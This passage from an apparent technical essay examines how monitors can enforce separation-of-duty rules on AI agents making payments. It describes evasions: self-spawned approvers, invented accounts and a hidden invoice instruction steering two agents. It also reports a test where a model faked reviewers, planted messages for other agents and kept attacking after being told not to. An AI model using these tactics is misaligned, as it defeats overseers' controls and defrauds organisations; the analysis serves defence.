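All these systems treat each fact in the log as true or false. But a fact may come from a classifier, such as one that estimates whether a message mentions a confidential project. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) extends Datalog monitoring to such cases. Its monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the rule and blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit.

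In one example, an agent tries to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first is confidential and 0.25 that the second is. If a monitor rounds each probability to yes or no at 0.5, it treats both messages as not confidential and lets the agent send them. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the two classifications were independent, it would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59. Both figures are above 0.5, so the monitor should block the call.

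Errors about related messages often occur together, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues don't assume that they are independent. Calculating the risk exactly would require considering every combination of uncertain facts, which takes too long during a run, so they use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. The approximation never underestimates the risk, so the monitor won't allow an action whose true risk is above the limit. It may overestimate the risk, however, and cause the monitor to block some safe actions.

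The probabilities can come from testing. For example, if a tool makes no errors in 100 independent trials, the method gives an upper bound of about 3% on its error rate at 95% confidence.

This approach could in principle handle an imperfect register of controlling parties. If there is at most a 3% chance that the register wrongly lists two approvers as separate parties, and at most a 2% chance that one of the approvals belongs to a different invoice, then the chance that either error undermines the two-approver rule is at most 5%. But the method assumes that attackers can't influence the errors. Someone who wants to approve their own payments would look for the accounts that the register gets wrong, so an error rate estimated from random samples could be far too low. The published tests cover other risks, mainly leaks of sensitive files.

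### Order or identity?

The table shows the tested or worked example in each system that is closest to an approval rule.

| System | Rule | What must match, besides the order |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT | Request approval before isolating a host | Nothing |
| Agent-C | Identify the customer before opening an order | The customer and the order's owner |
| VIGIL | Validate an estimate before using it | The validated estimate and the one used |
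| AgentLTL | Call tools in the required sequence | The arguments and the expected values |
| C-Trace | Record consent before sending marketing | The purpose of the consent and of the email |
| FORGE | Get a confirmation before querying drug labels | The session of the confirmation and of the query |

Several of these rules do more than check order, and Agent-C's even compares two people. But every comparison requires two things to be the same, whereas separation of duty requires two principals to be different. The systems probably check only for sameness because they mostly protect a user or company from an agent that makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions. For that purpose, whether the agent is serving the right customer or using the right file matters much more than which of several agents made the call.

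VIGIL logs each action, its arguments, its outcome and part of its output. AgentLTL logs the tool, arguments, result and position. Neither log has a field for the principal, and Elkoussy and Perez say that their current rules do not cover coordination between agents.

The rule languages are less of an obstacle. Agent-C's language already has a "not equal" operator, which the customer rule uses to exclude failed lookups. In VIGIL, a shared variable can only require equal values, but someone could write a separate ban on self-approval for each combination of principal and case in the log. In FORGE, one could write:

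Deny(*a*) :- Approves(*a*, *c*), Requests(*r*, *c*), SameParty(*a*, *r*).

This rule blocks an action *a* that approves case *c* if an action *r* requested the same case and the same party controls the principals that took *a* and *r*. The requests would have to come from the payment system's records, which FORGE can use as additional facts. FORGE's event graph alone may not be enough, because it links an action only to events that could have influenced it. If agent-17 requests a payment in one session and approves it in another, the graph may not connect the two actions.

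Ordinary authorization languages can sometimes express the rule too. A rule in Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, permits or forbids a request based on its principal, action, resource and context (*AutoCedar*, 2026). If each payment record stores its requester, a Cedar rule can compare the principal with that requester and forbid approval if they match. This is close to Nash and Poland's label on each invoice. A language that can compare a field only with a fixed value is much more limited. *Brain API* (2026), a control layer for agents, started with such a language and found that it covered less than a quarter of Cedar's published examples. The main obstacle, in 24 of 35 statements, was the need to compare one entity with another.

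Adding the principal's name is not always enough either. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval if agents can approve one another. Limits on the number of actions have a similar problem. The system in Fernandez's *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) let a single agent make only 2 of 500 repetitive requests without further review, but it counts each agent's requests separately, so *N* agents can make 2*N*.

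Some newer systems separate duties through permissions instead of log rules. In *L3M*, an agent that prepares a letter can't deliver it. In another example, one agent builds a program and a different agent runs it. The second agent receives a fingerprint of the exact file and can't change it, which prevents outdated approvals. These arrangements work well when the designer knows the sensitive steps in advance.

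### Rewriting the approval rule

CaMeLoT's rule for isolating a host needs several changes to become a separation-of-duty rule. Write isolate(*p*, *h*, *c*) if principal *p* isolates host *h* during incident *c*, request(*r*, *h*, *c*) if *r* asks for permission to do so, and grant(*q*, *h*, *c*) if *q* gives it. Let responder(*q*) mean that *q* is currently on the incident response team. Then:

ALWAYS ∀*p*, *h*, *c*: isolate(*p*, *h*, *c*) → ∃*q*: ONCE (grant(*q*, *h*, *c*) ∧ responder(*q*)) ∧ party(*q*) ≠ party(*p*) ∧ ∀*r*: (ONCE request(*r*, *h*, *c*) → party(*q*) ≠ party(*r*))

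In words, before anyone isolates a host, a member of the response team must have approved isolating that host in that incident. The party that controls the approver must not also control whoever isolates the host or anyone who asked for permission. The same formula works for blocking an address or disabling an account, with the action and object changed.

Suppose agent-17 requests approval, gets no answer and isolates the host anyway. The resulting log satisfies the original rule but violates the new one, because it contains no grant. Now suppose agent-17 starts agent-18, which grants the request. The log still satisfies the original rule, but it violates the new one if agent-18 is not on the response team or if the register lists the same controlling party for both agents.

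Checking the new rule requires information that CaMeLoT's safe plan mostly lacks:

| Field needed | Is it in the safe plan? |
|---|---|
| Principal that isolates the host | No |
| Principal that requests approval | No |
| Principal that answers, and its role at the time | No |
| The answer itself | No, because the plan ignores the reply |
| Host that the approval covers | No, the request names only the incident ticket |
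| Incident that the isolation belongs to | No, the call names only the host |
| Controlling party of each principal | No, this needs a separate register |

Most of these gaps are easy to fill if the approval tool and the isolation tool both write to the log. But no plan can contain the answer to the approval request, since nobody has given it yet. A sensible arrangement would be to use CaMeLoT to reject plans that never ask for approval, which avoids running a long investigation that can't end in an authorised isolation. A monitor would then check the full rule when the agent tries to isolate the host, and block the isolation if it is unauthorised.

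### Benchmarks for separation of duty

None of the benchmarks above tests whether a checker detects that the same party requested and approved an action. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks agents' traces against temporal formulas, but its logic has no variables for principals, so a ban on self-approval would need a separate formula for each principal.

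*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes pairs of payment-approval cases that differ in one detail. In one case, a company has announced that it will lower a supervisor's approval limit from $100,000 to $50,000 on 1 November. On 19 October, an agent receives a payment of $86,400. The agent should register and approve the payment because the old limit still applies, and it fails the test if it declines. In the paired case, the change has a different effective date and the agent must not approve. This is a good test of whether an agent checks which policy is in force. But if registering a payment counts as requesting it, the benchmark's correct answer breaks the rule against self-approval.

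AuthorityLens, which counts the principals needed for each outcome, comes closest to measuring separation. In a banking example from Chen and colleagues, adding a separate payment reviewer leaves the same payments possible but requires two principals to take part. AuthorityLens measures what a configuration permits, so it can't test whether a checker recognises a violation in a log.

A suitable benchmark could use the paired design of *DEPUTYBENCH*. Both logs in a pair would have the same calls, amounts and order, and in each log the requester and approver would have different names. Different parties would control the requester and approver in one log, while the same party would control both in the other. A checker that uses only the order of calls, or only the names, would give both logs the same verdict and get exactly one of each pair right.

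## When do two agents count as two principals?

A checker can tell the two logs in such a pair apart only if it has a record of who controls each principal. In the guarantee, this record is a register, and assumption 4 is that the register is correct at the time of each event. A company can fill in the register for its employees from the staff list. Filling it in for agents is harder, because new agents can appear during a payment, and an agent may be following instructions from someone other than its owner.

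### Users, principals and processes

Simon and Zurko, following Sandhu, distinguish human users and their principals from processes, which are running programs that act under a principal. If Ruth, who works in accounts, logs in once and opens a spreadsheet and the payment software, there is one user, one principal and two processes.

Ruth's processes may start hundreds of others, but they all run under Ruth's account, so a rule that compares principals treats them as one. The rule could still fail if Ruth had two accounts, but this was fairly rare because the firm issued accounts when it hired people and employees couldn't create their own. Ruth needed a colleague's password or an administrator's help to appear in the log under a second name. "Different principal" was therefore a reasonable substitute for "different person", though this depended more on the firm's personnel procedures than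 on the software.

Simon and Zurko's software depended on accounts changing slowly. The "actors" that group a person's accounts existed only in the written policy, and the part of the software that decided on each request dealt only with principals. The software checked the ban on overlapping roles when administrators built the policy, and not at each request. Checking at that stage is fine if a few accounts change each month, but it would miss an agent that was created at 10:02 and approved a payment at 10:03.

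An agent is a process, since it is a running program. It is often also a principal, because many organisations give each agent its own credential. It makes choices, as a user does, but it is not a controlling party as defined earlier, because only a person or an organisation can be one. Two agents therefore count as two parties only if different people or organisations control them.

### Four ways to get two names from one party

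In the earlier example, Agent-17 requests a payment of 48,000 euros, and the two-approver rule requires approvals from two other principals. The log can satisfy this rule in at least four ways even though a single party decided everything.

*One person runs several agents.* Ruth tells agent-17 to request the payment and tells agent-22 and agent-31 to approve whatever arrives from agent-17. All three names are different, so the formula holds. Ruth needs no special skill to set this up. *Application card*, from GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, describes a desktop application in which one person directs several agent sessions in parallel. The extra agents may still catch a mistyped amount, but they do not protect against Ruth.

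*An agent starts its own approvers.* Agent-17 starts agent-18 and agent-19, each with a new credential, and both approve its request. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, GitHub's toolkit for building agents can automatically hand work to sub-agents based on the user's inferred intent. If the sub-agents used agent-17's credential, the log would show agent-17 approving its own request, and the rule against self-approval would catch it. Separate credentials are usually good practice because they let an auditor see which agent did what, but here they cause the check to miss the violation.

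*An agent creates accounts.* Suppose the approval website lets anyone with a company email address register, and agent-17 can create such addresses. It registers two accounts under invented names and approves the payment from both. Agent-17 has created new principals but no new agents, so a rule that treats an agent and its sub-agents as one party would not catch this.

*One text steers two agents.* Ruth owns agent-22, and her colleague Oskar owns agent-31. Both agents read the invoice, which contains a line in white letters telling any AI system that processes it to approve the payment, and both comply. The agents have different names and owners, but whoever wrote the invoice made the decision.

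The formula passes in every case. What differs is how much evidence an auditor could find:

| Case | Who decided on both approvals | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents, one person | Ruth | A record of whom each agent acts for |
| Sub-agents | Whoever directs agent-17 | The events that started the sub-agents |
| Created accounts | Whoever directs agent-17 | The records of the systems that issued the accounts |
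| Injected text | The invoice's author | The invoice itself, and the events that show both agents reading it |

### The fake accounts of July 2026

An agent has already created accounts to get its own work approved. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code.

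Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the episode from AISI's technical report. One account proposed the code and, when a member of the public warned that it contained malware, denied this. A second account, posing as another person, then wrote that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. The model's summarised reasoning includes a plan to delay this message so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

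This resembles the case of the invented approvers, except that the second account's endorsement was meant to persuade a maintainer who still had to make the decision. AISI reports that a human maintainer refused. A system that released the code after favourable reviews from any two accounts would not have required the maintainer's approval.

The incident also involved the reverse problem, in which several agents used one account. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A register of who first opened each account would have been out of date by then.

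The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. These numbers don't measure how often an accounts agent would invent an approver, but they make the possibility hard to dismiss. The model created a second reviewer, without being asked, because doing so would help it finish its task, and a two-approver rule gives a payment agent the same incentive.

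### Following delegation back to its root

A checker can fix this by comparing controlling parties instead of names. To find an agent's controlling party, it can follow *delegation records*, which are records of one party or principal giving another the authority to act, for example by starting it, issuing its credential or giving it standing instructions. These records form a *delegation graph*. Tracing the graph back from an agent eventually leads to someone to whom nobody delegated, called the *root*.

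Here is a small invented graph with five principals, all of them agents, and two roots, Ruth and Oskar:

| Time | Who delegates | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ruth | agent-17 |
| 09:05 | Oskar | agent-31 |
| 10:02 | agent-17 | agent-18 |
| 10:03 | agent-18 | agent-22 |
| 10:04 | agent-31 | agent-40 |

To find who controls agent-22, the checker goes from agent-22 to agent-18, then to agent-17, then to Ruth. So party(*p*) is Ruth for all three agents. Agent-31 and agent-40 lead to Oskar, so party(*p*) is Oskar for those two.

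The full two-approver rule, with parties in place of names, is:

ALWAYS ∀*c*: release(*c*) → ∃*p*, *q*: party(*p*) ≠ party(*q*) ∧ ONCE approve(*p*, *c*) ∧ ONCE approve(*q*, *c*) ∧ ∀*r*: (ONCE request(*r*, *c*) → party(*r*) ≠ party(*p*) ∧ party(*r*) ≠ party(*q*))

In words, two different parties must have approved the payment, and neither of them may control an agent that requested it. The guarantee used a shorter formula without the condition about the requester. The two versions give different results here. If agent-17 makes the request, there are six ways to choose two approvers from the other four agents:

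| Approvers | Different names | Two parties approved | Two parties other than the requester's approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-18 and agent-22 | passes | fails | fails |
| agent-31 and agent-40 | passes | fails | fails |
| one of Ruth's and one of Oskar's (four pairs) | passes | passes | fails |

The full rule needs three parties and there are only two, so every pair fails it, and starting more agents can't help. This problem didn't show under the name-based version because Ruth alone could satisfy it. A firm with only two people could instead require one approval from a party other than the requester's. Any pair that includes agent-31 or agent-40 would satisfy that rule, and a payment would still need both Ruth and Oskar.

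The checker has to use the records as they stood when each approval happened. If Oskar goes on leave at noon and Ruth takes over agent-31, its morning approvals still count as Oskar's and its afternoon ones as Ruth's.

An agent can also have more than one root. Suppose Ruth gets permission to give agent-31 standing instructions as well. Let roots(*p*) be the set of all roots that lead to *p*. Now roots(agent-31) is {Ruth, Oskar}, while roots(agent-22) is {Ruth}. These sets are different, but Ruth has a hand in both approvals. The right condition is therefore that the sets have no member in common:

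roots(*p*) ∩ roots(*q*) = ∅

Agent-40 inherits both roots from agent-31, so no pair of approvers satisfies this condition any more. (The checker should also reject an agent with no root at all. Two agents that instruct only each other have an empty set of roots, and an empty set has no member in common with anything.)

Deciding where to stop takes some judgement. If the IT department issues every credential and the graph counts that as delegation, all agents have the IT department as a root and no payment ever goes through. For a rule within one company, it seems best to follow who directs each agent's work and stop at individual employees. For a rule between two companies, such as a buyer and an outside auditor, the companies could be the roots. Leaving out the IT department creates a risk, though, because an administrator who can issue credentials in other people's names could supply both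 approvals.

### Signatures and enrolment

An agent could try to pass as independent by writing a false record. For example, Agent-18 might add a line saying that Oskar had started it. The usual protection is to have whoever delegates sign the record with a cryptographic key. Agent-18 doesn't have Oskar's key, so it can't forge a record that leads to him.

Signatures don't help if a record is missing. If agent-17 creates an account under an invented name and writes no delegation record, the new account looks like a root, just as an honest new employee's would. The organisation therefore needs a list of permitted roots, which it draws up by checking people's identities outside the system, as Simon and Zurko's administrators had to do when they grouped accounts. An approval counts only if every chain behind it ends at someone on the list.

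This enrolment should take place before the case opens. Otherwise, a requester who needs another approver has a reason and an opportunity to enrol one. The restriction applies only to roots. Agent-17 can start any number of sub-agents during the payment, because they inherit Ruth as their root and add no new party. A patient fraudster could still enrol a fictitious employee months ahead, but would have to deceive whoever checks identities.

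A signature also can't show who is using the key. If Ruth copies agent-31's credential, her approvals carry Oskar's name and the chain is valid. The reused accounts in AISI's test show how easily this happens when one agent can leave credentials where another will find them. Keys that can't leave the agent's machine would make this harder.

Telling agents not to approve requests from their own side may not stop them from doing so. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested a related instruction, which told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation. The models still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations on which they gave a clear decision, and one treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

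Asking agents about other parties is not much better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

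The model also made poor inferences about who was human. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. A register of controlling parties should therefore come from the systems that issue credentials and start agents, not from what an agent infers or reports about the accounts it encounters.

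### GitHub's approval rule

GitHub already applies a simple version of the repair. Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a *pull request*, and a project can require a number of approvals before anyone merges it. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can also open pull requests. If Ruth asks Copilot for a change and then approves it, the author and the approver have different names, so a rule that compared only names would count her approval.

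If Ruth asks Copilot for a pull request, she can still click "approve", but GitHub does not count her approval towards the required number, much as the two-approver formula ignores an approval by the requester. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their approval of a Copilot pull request won't count and that another reviewer must approve it. Another GitHub page ties the rule to the person who asked Copilot for the pull request.

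This requires a record of who assigned each task. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that every commit (a saved set of changes) names the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. In the delegation graph, GitHub follows one arrow back from the agent to a person. That is enough when a person assigns the task to Copilot directly, but GitHub would need to follow more arrows if Ruth's own agent assigned it under a separate account.

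The rule, as GitHub states it, also covers only the person who asked for the pull request. A reviewer can tell Copilot to make changes by mentioning Copilot in a comment. If Oskar does this and then approves the result, he is approving work that he partly directed. The same gap appeared when agent-22 corrected the supplier's account number and then approved its own correction. Treating everyone who directed the change as a requester solves both cases.

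The question became harder in September 2026, when Copilot became able to approve pull requests as well as write them. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number of approvals. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub does not say in either announcement whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot also wrote the code.

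Suppose that it can. If Ruth asks for both the change and the review, both lead back to her, and the repaired rule rejects the approval. But if the project requests reviews automatically, the reviewer's root is arguably the administrator who set up those requests. The repaired rule would then accept the approval, because the administrator and Ruth are different people.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how far Ruth can influence the reviewer, and she can influence it quite directly. Projects can include files with instructions for how Copilot should review code. According to GitHub, Copilot reads these files from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so developers can try out new instructions before merging them. Whoever proposes a change can therefore also rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. This matters much more when the review counts as an approval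 than when it is only a comment.

Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, so they could exclude the instruction files and have a person approve any change to them. The author would still have some influence over the review, because the review prompt also includes the pull request's title and description, which the author writes.

### A rule that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act is stricter in one narrow area: high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a person from camera footage. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law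 considers it disproportionate.

The Act originally set this to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company, so two agents can't meet the requirement however many credentials they have. Two agents with different human roots can't meet it either. If Ruth and Oskar each tell an agent to confirm identifications, the delegation graph has two roots and the repaired formula passes, but neither of them has verified anything. A checker for Article 14(5) would have to require two confirmations that people gave themselves:

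ALWAYS ∀*i*: act_on(*i*) → ∃*p*, *q*: *p* ≠ *q* ∧ person(*p*) ∧ person(*q*) ∧ ONCE confirm(*p*, *i*) ∧ ONCE confirm(*q*, *i*)

Here *i* is an identification, *p* and *q* are people, and confirm(*p*, *i*) means that *p* personally confirmed *i*. The formula avoids delegation chains, but it relies on the log recording confirmations correctly. If an agent confirms an identification through Oskar's browser while he is logged in, the log will show a confirmation by Oskar that he never gave. To prevent this, the organisation would need a confirmation step that only a human can complete. The formula also leaves out competence, training and authority, which would need separate records.

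### When a text controls both agents

The repaired formula handles three of the four cases. Ruth's three agents share a root, sub-agents inherit their parent's root, and accounts under invented names lead back to nobody on the list. The formula doesn't handle the invoice with the hidden instruction, because agent-22 leads back to Ruth and agent-31 to Oskar. Both signatures are valid, and both people enrolled long before the case opened. If a third employee's agent made the request, the log satisfies even the full rule.

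The author of the invoice controlled both agents when they gave these two approvals. The register lists Ruth and Oskar as the controlling parties, so it was wrong about both agents at that time. This does not contradict the guarantee, which depends on assumption 4, and assumption 4 is false in this case. But that can't be detected from the delegation records or the signatures. A delegation record shows who was entitled to direct an agent, which is usually also who directed it, but injected text lets someone else direct the agent.

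Security researchers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Simon and Zurko discuss a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function, that approves an order for the program's author without the approver's knowledge. If an officer in charge of authorising payments ran such a program, they add, it could easily submit both authorisations the policy required. Their remedy was to have the user acknowledge each use of a powerful role through a trusted part of the system that the Trojan horse could not operate.

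The same remedy works for agents if Ruth and Oskar each confirm the payment on a screen that their agents can't control, because a hidden line in the invoice would have no effect on that screen. But the agents would then only prepare approvals for people to give, and a company that wanted agents to approve thousands of invoices would lose most of the benefit. It could require this confirmation only for large payments, such as one of 48,000 euros.

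Another idea is to treat texts as possible controllers, by adding an arrow to the graph from every document to every agent that reads it and requiring that approvers have no root in common. This catches the hidden instruction, because both agents now have the invoice as a root. But it also blocks every honest payment when the approvers have to read the invoice, because the graph can show only that a text could have influenced both agents, not whether it did.

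It is more practical to let only one approver read the whole invoice. Agent-22 could read all of it, while agent-31 receives only the amount, the supplier's number and the bank account, and compares them with the purchase order and the supplier database. The hidden sentence then reaches only agent-22, so it can steer at most one of the two approvals. The drawback is that agent-31 can't notice anything odd in the rest of the invoice, such as goods the company never buys. CaMeL similarly keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan.

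This works only if agent-22 can't pass the instruction on. An agent controlled by a text may write comments, messages or files that the other approver later reads. In the July incident, the agent planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might pick them up. The diagram Willison reproduces also mentions a fake automated message, left for the next AI agent, saying that the malicious change had already been approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* assumes that an attacker may control the agent whose actions it checks, but leaves collusion between agents out of scope.

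A company can keep the approvers separate by sending each one its inputs directly from the payment system and blocking messages between them until both have decided. The log can help confirm this if it records what each agent read as well as what it did. For each pair of approvals, an auditor could then list the texts that both agents had read and search them for instructions. This takes a few minutes if the agents shared only a short invoice, but much longer if both had read many messages from the same mailbox.

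## What counts as the sensitive action, and as the same task?

Keeping two approvers apart doesn't help if the money leaves by a route the rule doesn't cover, or if the request and the approval have different case numbers in the log. The guarantee therefore assumes that every route to the payment produces a release event (assumption 1) and that each event is logged under the case it actually concerned (assumption 3). Both assumptions are harder to meet with agents than with older workflow software.

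### Actions and effects

A separation-of-duty rule restricts actions, such as releasing a payment, but the harm comes from an effect, such as money reaching the wrong account. In Sandhu's voucher system, no money moves without a voucher, so a rule about issuing cheques also restricts how money leaves.

When an agent uses a command line, the log entry names the tool, "shell", but the effect depends on the command. One command might call the bank's interface, another might run a script that calls it, and a third might change a row in the payments database. No program can work out what every possible command will do from its text. Lists of forbidden text are also easy to get around, even by accident. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) gives "rm -rf /", an instruction to delete every file on a computer, as an example of text that should block a command. But "rm -r -f /" means the same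 thing and doesn't contain that text.

A rule about actions can miss an effect in three ways. First, a different action can have the same effect. If a payment needs two approvals but a customer refund needs none, agent-17 can send the 48,000 euros as a refund. The log then contains no release event, so the checker has nothing to test.

An agent can also prepare something that a trusted process later carries out. Suppose a nightly program sends the bank every payment listed in a file, and agent-17 can write to that file. Rule (b), two approvers, still works if it covers the nightly program, but a company may have exempted the program because it trusts it. The supplier database creates a similar problem. Agent-22 and agent-31 approve "48,000 euros to supplier 311", agent-17 then changes that supplier's bank account, and the payment service looks up the new account when it releases the money.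 Rule (c), current approvals, still holds because the approved content and the released content are both "48,000 euros to supplier 311". To catch the change, the recorded content has to include the account number the payment service uses.

Finally, an agent can divide one action into parts that are each too small for the rule to apply.

### Five payments of 9,600 euros

Suppose rule (b) applies only to payments above 10,000 euros. Agent-17 splits the 48,000 euros into five payments of 9,600, each with its own case. The payment service releases all five without any approval, and the log passes.

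*Embedding the science of behaviour to improve controls*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns that employees also split orders or use corporate cards when approval thresholds tighten. An agent can do the same without bad intent. If its tool rejects the full payment with a message about the 10,000-euro limit, splitting it into five smaller ones is an obvious way to finish the task.

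The solution is a rule on the total over a period. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, add sums, counts and averages to the temporal logic used for the payment rules. Their example is that a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. For payments, let *T*(*s*) be the total released to supplier *s* in the last 31 days, including the current payment, and write two_approvers(*c*) for the condition that rule (b) places on a release in case *c*. The new rule is:

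ALWAYS ∀*c*, *s*: release(*c*, *s*) ∧ *T*(*s*) > 10,000 → two_approvers(*c*)

The first payment of 9,600 euros still goes through. The second brings the total to 19,200, so it needs two approvals, as do the other three. The rule therefore limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. At most 10,000 euros can go to any one supplier in any 31 days without two approvals. The approvers should see all the payments in the total, because a single payment of 9,600 euros looks harmless.

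The formula counts identical records once, so it can leave repeated payments out of the total. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3, then 3 again a few days later, and the total is 12 instead of 15. Five payments of exactly 9,600 euros to one supplier would likewise add up to 9,600, and all five would pass. Including a unique payment number in each release event, and in the records being summed, fixes this because each payment is then counted separately.

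The organisation also has to decide which payments to add together. A total per supplier misses five payments to five suppliers that one fraudster owns, and a total per requesting agent misses five agents that make one request each. A total for the party that controls the requester catches both, but a clerk whose agents pay all the firm's bills might exceed 10,000 euros every morning. *Collecting Examples for Instance-Spanning Constraints* (Rinderle-Ma, Gall and colleagues, 2016) lists similar limits on one customer's loans over a month and on the loans that one user handles in a day. None of these totals would stop someone who sends 9,600 euros every 31 days, and that person would have the full 48,000 after 124 days.

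False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a courier company charges 2,800 euros a week. The fourth payment brings the 31-day total to 11,200 euros, and the total stays above the 10,000-euro limit with every later payment. In the first year, 49 of the 52 payments would need two approvals, though none is close to the limit on its own. Svanberg (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing*, notes that automated audit systems often produce so many exceptions that auditors don't know which to investigate.

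Coupa's *Managing Purchase Requisitions with Spend Guard* describes a commercial alert for split orders that filters out recurring invoices and employees whose jobs require frequent orders. This reduces false alarms, but an order split into five equal payments to one supplier can look a lot like a recurring invoice. ICAEW suggests approving a project's budget in advance instead of approving each transaction. Two people could approve 150,000 euros a year for the courier, and a monitor would then only check that the payments stay within that amount. This seems better than a filter because two people have still agreed to the total.

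### Which events belong to the same case?

The three original payment rules compare events only within a case, so a conflict can vanish if two events have different case numbers. Suppose agent-17 requests payment of invoice 4412. The payment system records the request, but its reply never arrives. Agent-17 hands the job to agent-22, which submits the request again, and the system opens a second case:

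| Event | Principal | Action | Invoice | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent-17 | requests payment | 4412 | 5001 |
| 2 | agent-22 | requests payment | 4412 | 5002 |
| 3 | agent-17 | approves payment | 4412 | 5002 |
| 4 | agent-31 | approves payment | 4412 | 5002 |
| 5 | payment service | releases payment | 4412 | 5002 |

In case 5002, agent-22 made the request and two other agents approved it, so rules (a) and (b) hold. If the checker groups events by invoice instead of by case, rule (a), which forbids self-approval, fails at event 3 because agent-17 requested the same payment at event 1. Rule (b) fails at event 5 because agent-31 is the only approver who didn't request the payment.

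Agents frequently retry and hand over work, and their logs often lack the links needed to connect related entries. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that only some approaches record the context of a delegation or the lineage of an event. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that raw agent logs are chronological and rarely show dependencies between steps.

Using the session as the case makes such links unnecessary. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this to test conversational agents. But an accounts agent may handle forty invoices in one long session, and treating that session as one case leads to the same false comparisons as treating each trace as a case.

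Shared memory causes a different problem. Suppose agent-17 saves a note for other agents that supplier 311 has a new bank account. A week later, agent-40 uses the note to request payment of another invoice, and agent-17 approves it. Agent-17 chose the account and approved the payment, but its only event in that case is the approval. Grouping events by invoice doesn't help. The log would also have to show that agent-17 wrote the note and agent-40 read it.

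### Working out missing case numbers

Process mining, the study of how organisations work from their event logs, has methods for restoring missing case numbers. Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, describe four types, which use event names alone, a process model with timestamps, rules about the data, or similarities between events. Their own method starts with a guess and repeatedly reassigns events. It ranks assignments first by how well they fit the process model, then by how well they fit the data rules, and then by how similar the time taken by each activity is across cases.

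In simulations, its score for recovering whole cases exactly fell by about 19% as logs grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, and by about 18% as more cases overlapped. Its score for recovering the typical sequences of activities fell by only about 4% and 2%. Recovering typical sequences is good enough for studying how a process usually runs, but separation of duty depends on who did what to a particular payment. Data rules raised the exact-recovery score by 46% on a log of loan applications, but that run took 13 hours, which is far too slow for blocking payments. *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime* (Helal, 2020) presents a method that assigns case numbers to live events and gives each assignment a percentage of trust. But the method needs a process model and information about how long tasks take, which may not exist for an agent that chooses its own steps.

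Such methods could also hide the violations a checker should find, because they favour assignments that fit the expected process. If a data rule requires the requester and approver to differ, the method will tend to put agent-17's request and agent-17's approval in different cases. Inferred case numbers may help an investigator decide where to look, but they shouldn't determine whether a payment passes. As with the data labels in C-Trace, it is safer to take the case from a field that the payment system fills in.

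### When one event belongs to several cases

Even a correct case number can be too simple, because one approval may cover twenty invoices. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020) defines three problems that arise when a log forces such events into one type of case, and *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) illustrates them with orders and invoices. Each can mislead a separation-of-duty check:

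| Problem | What happens to the log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | An event with no object of the chosen type disappears | If each invoice is a case, a change to a supplier's bank account belongs to no case |
| Convergence | An event with several objects appears once for each | One payment of 9,000 euros for three invoices adds 27,000 to the supplier's total |
| Divergence | One case contains several separate instances of an activity | If an order has two invoices, an agent that requests payment of one and approves the other seems to approve its own request |

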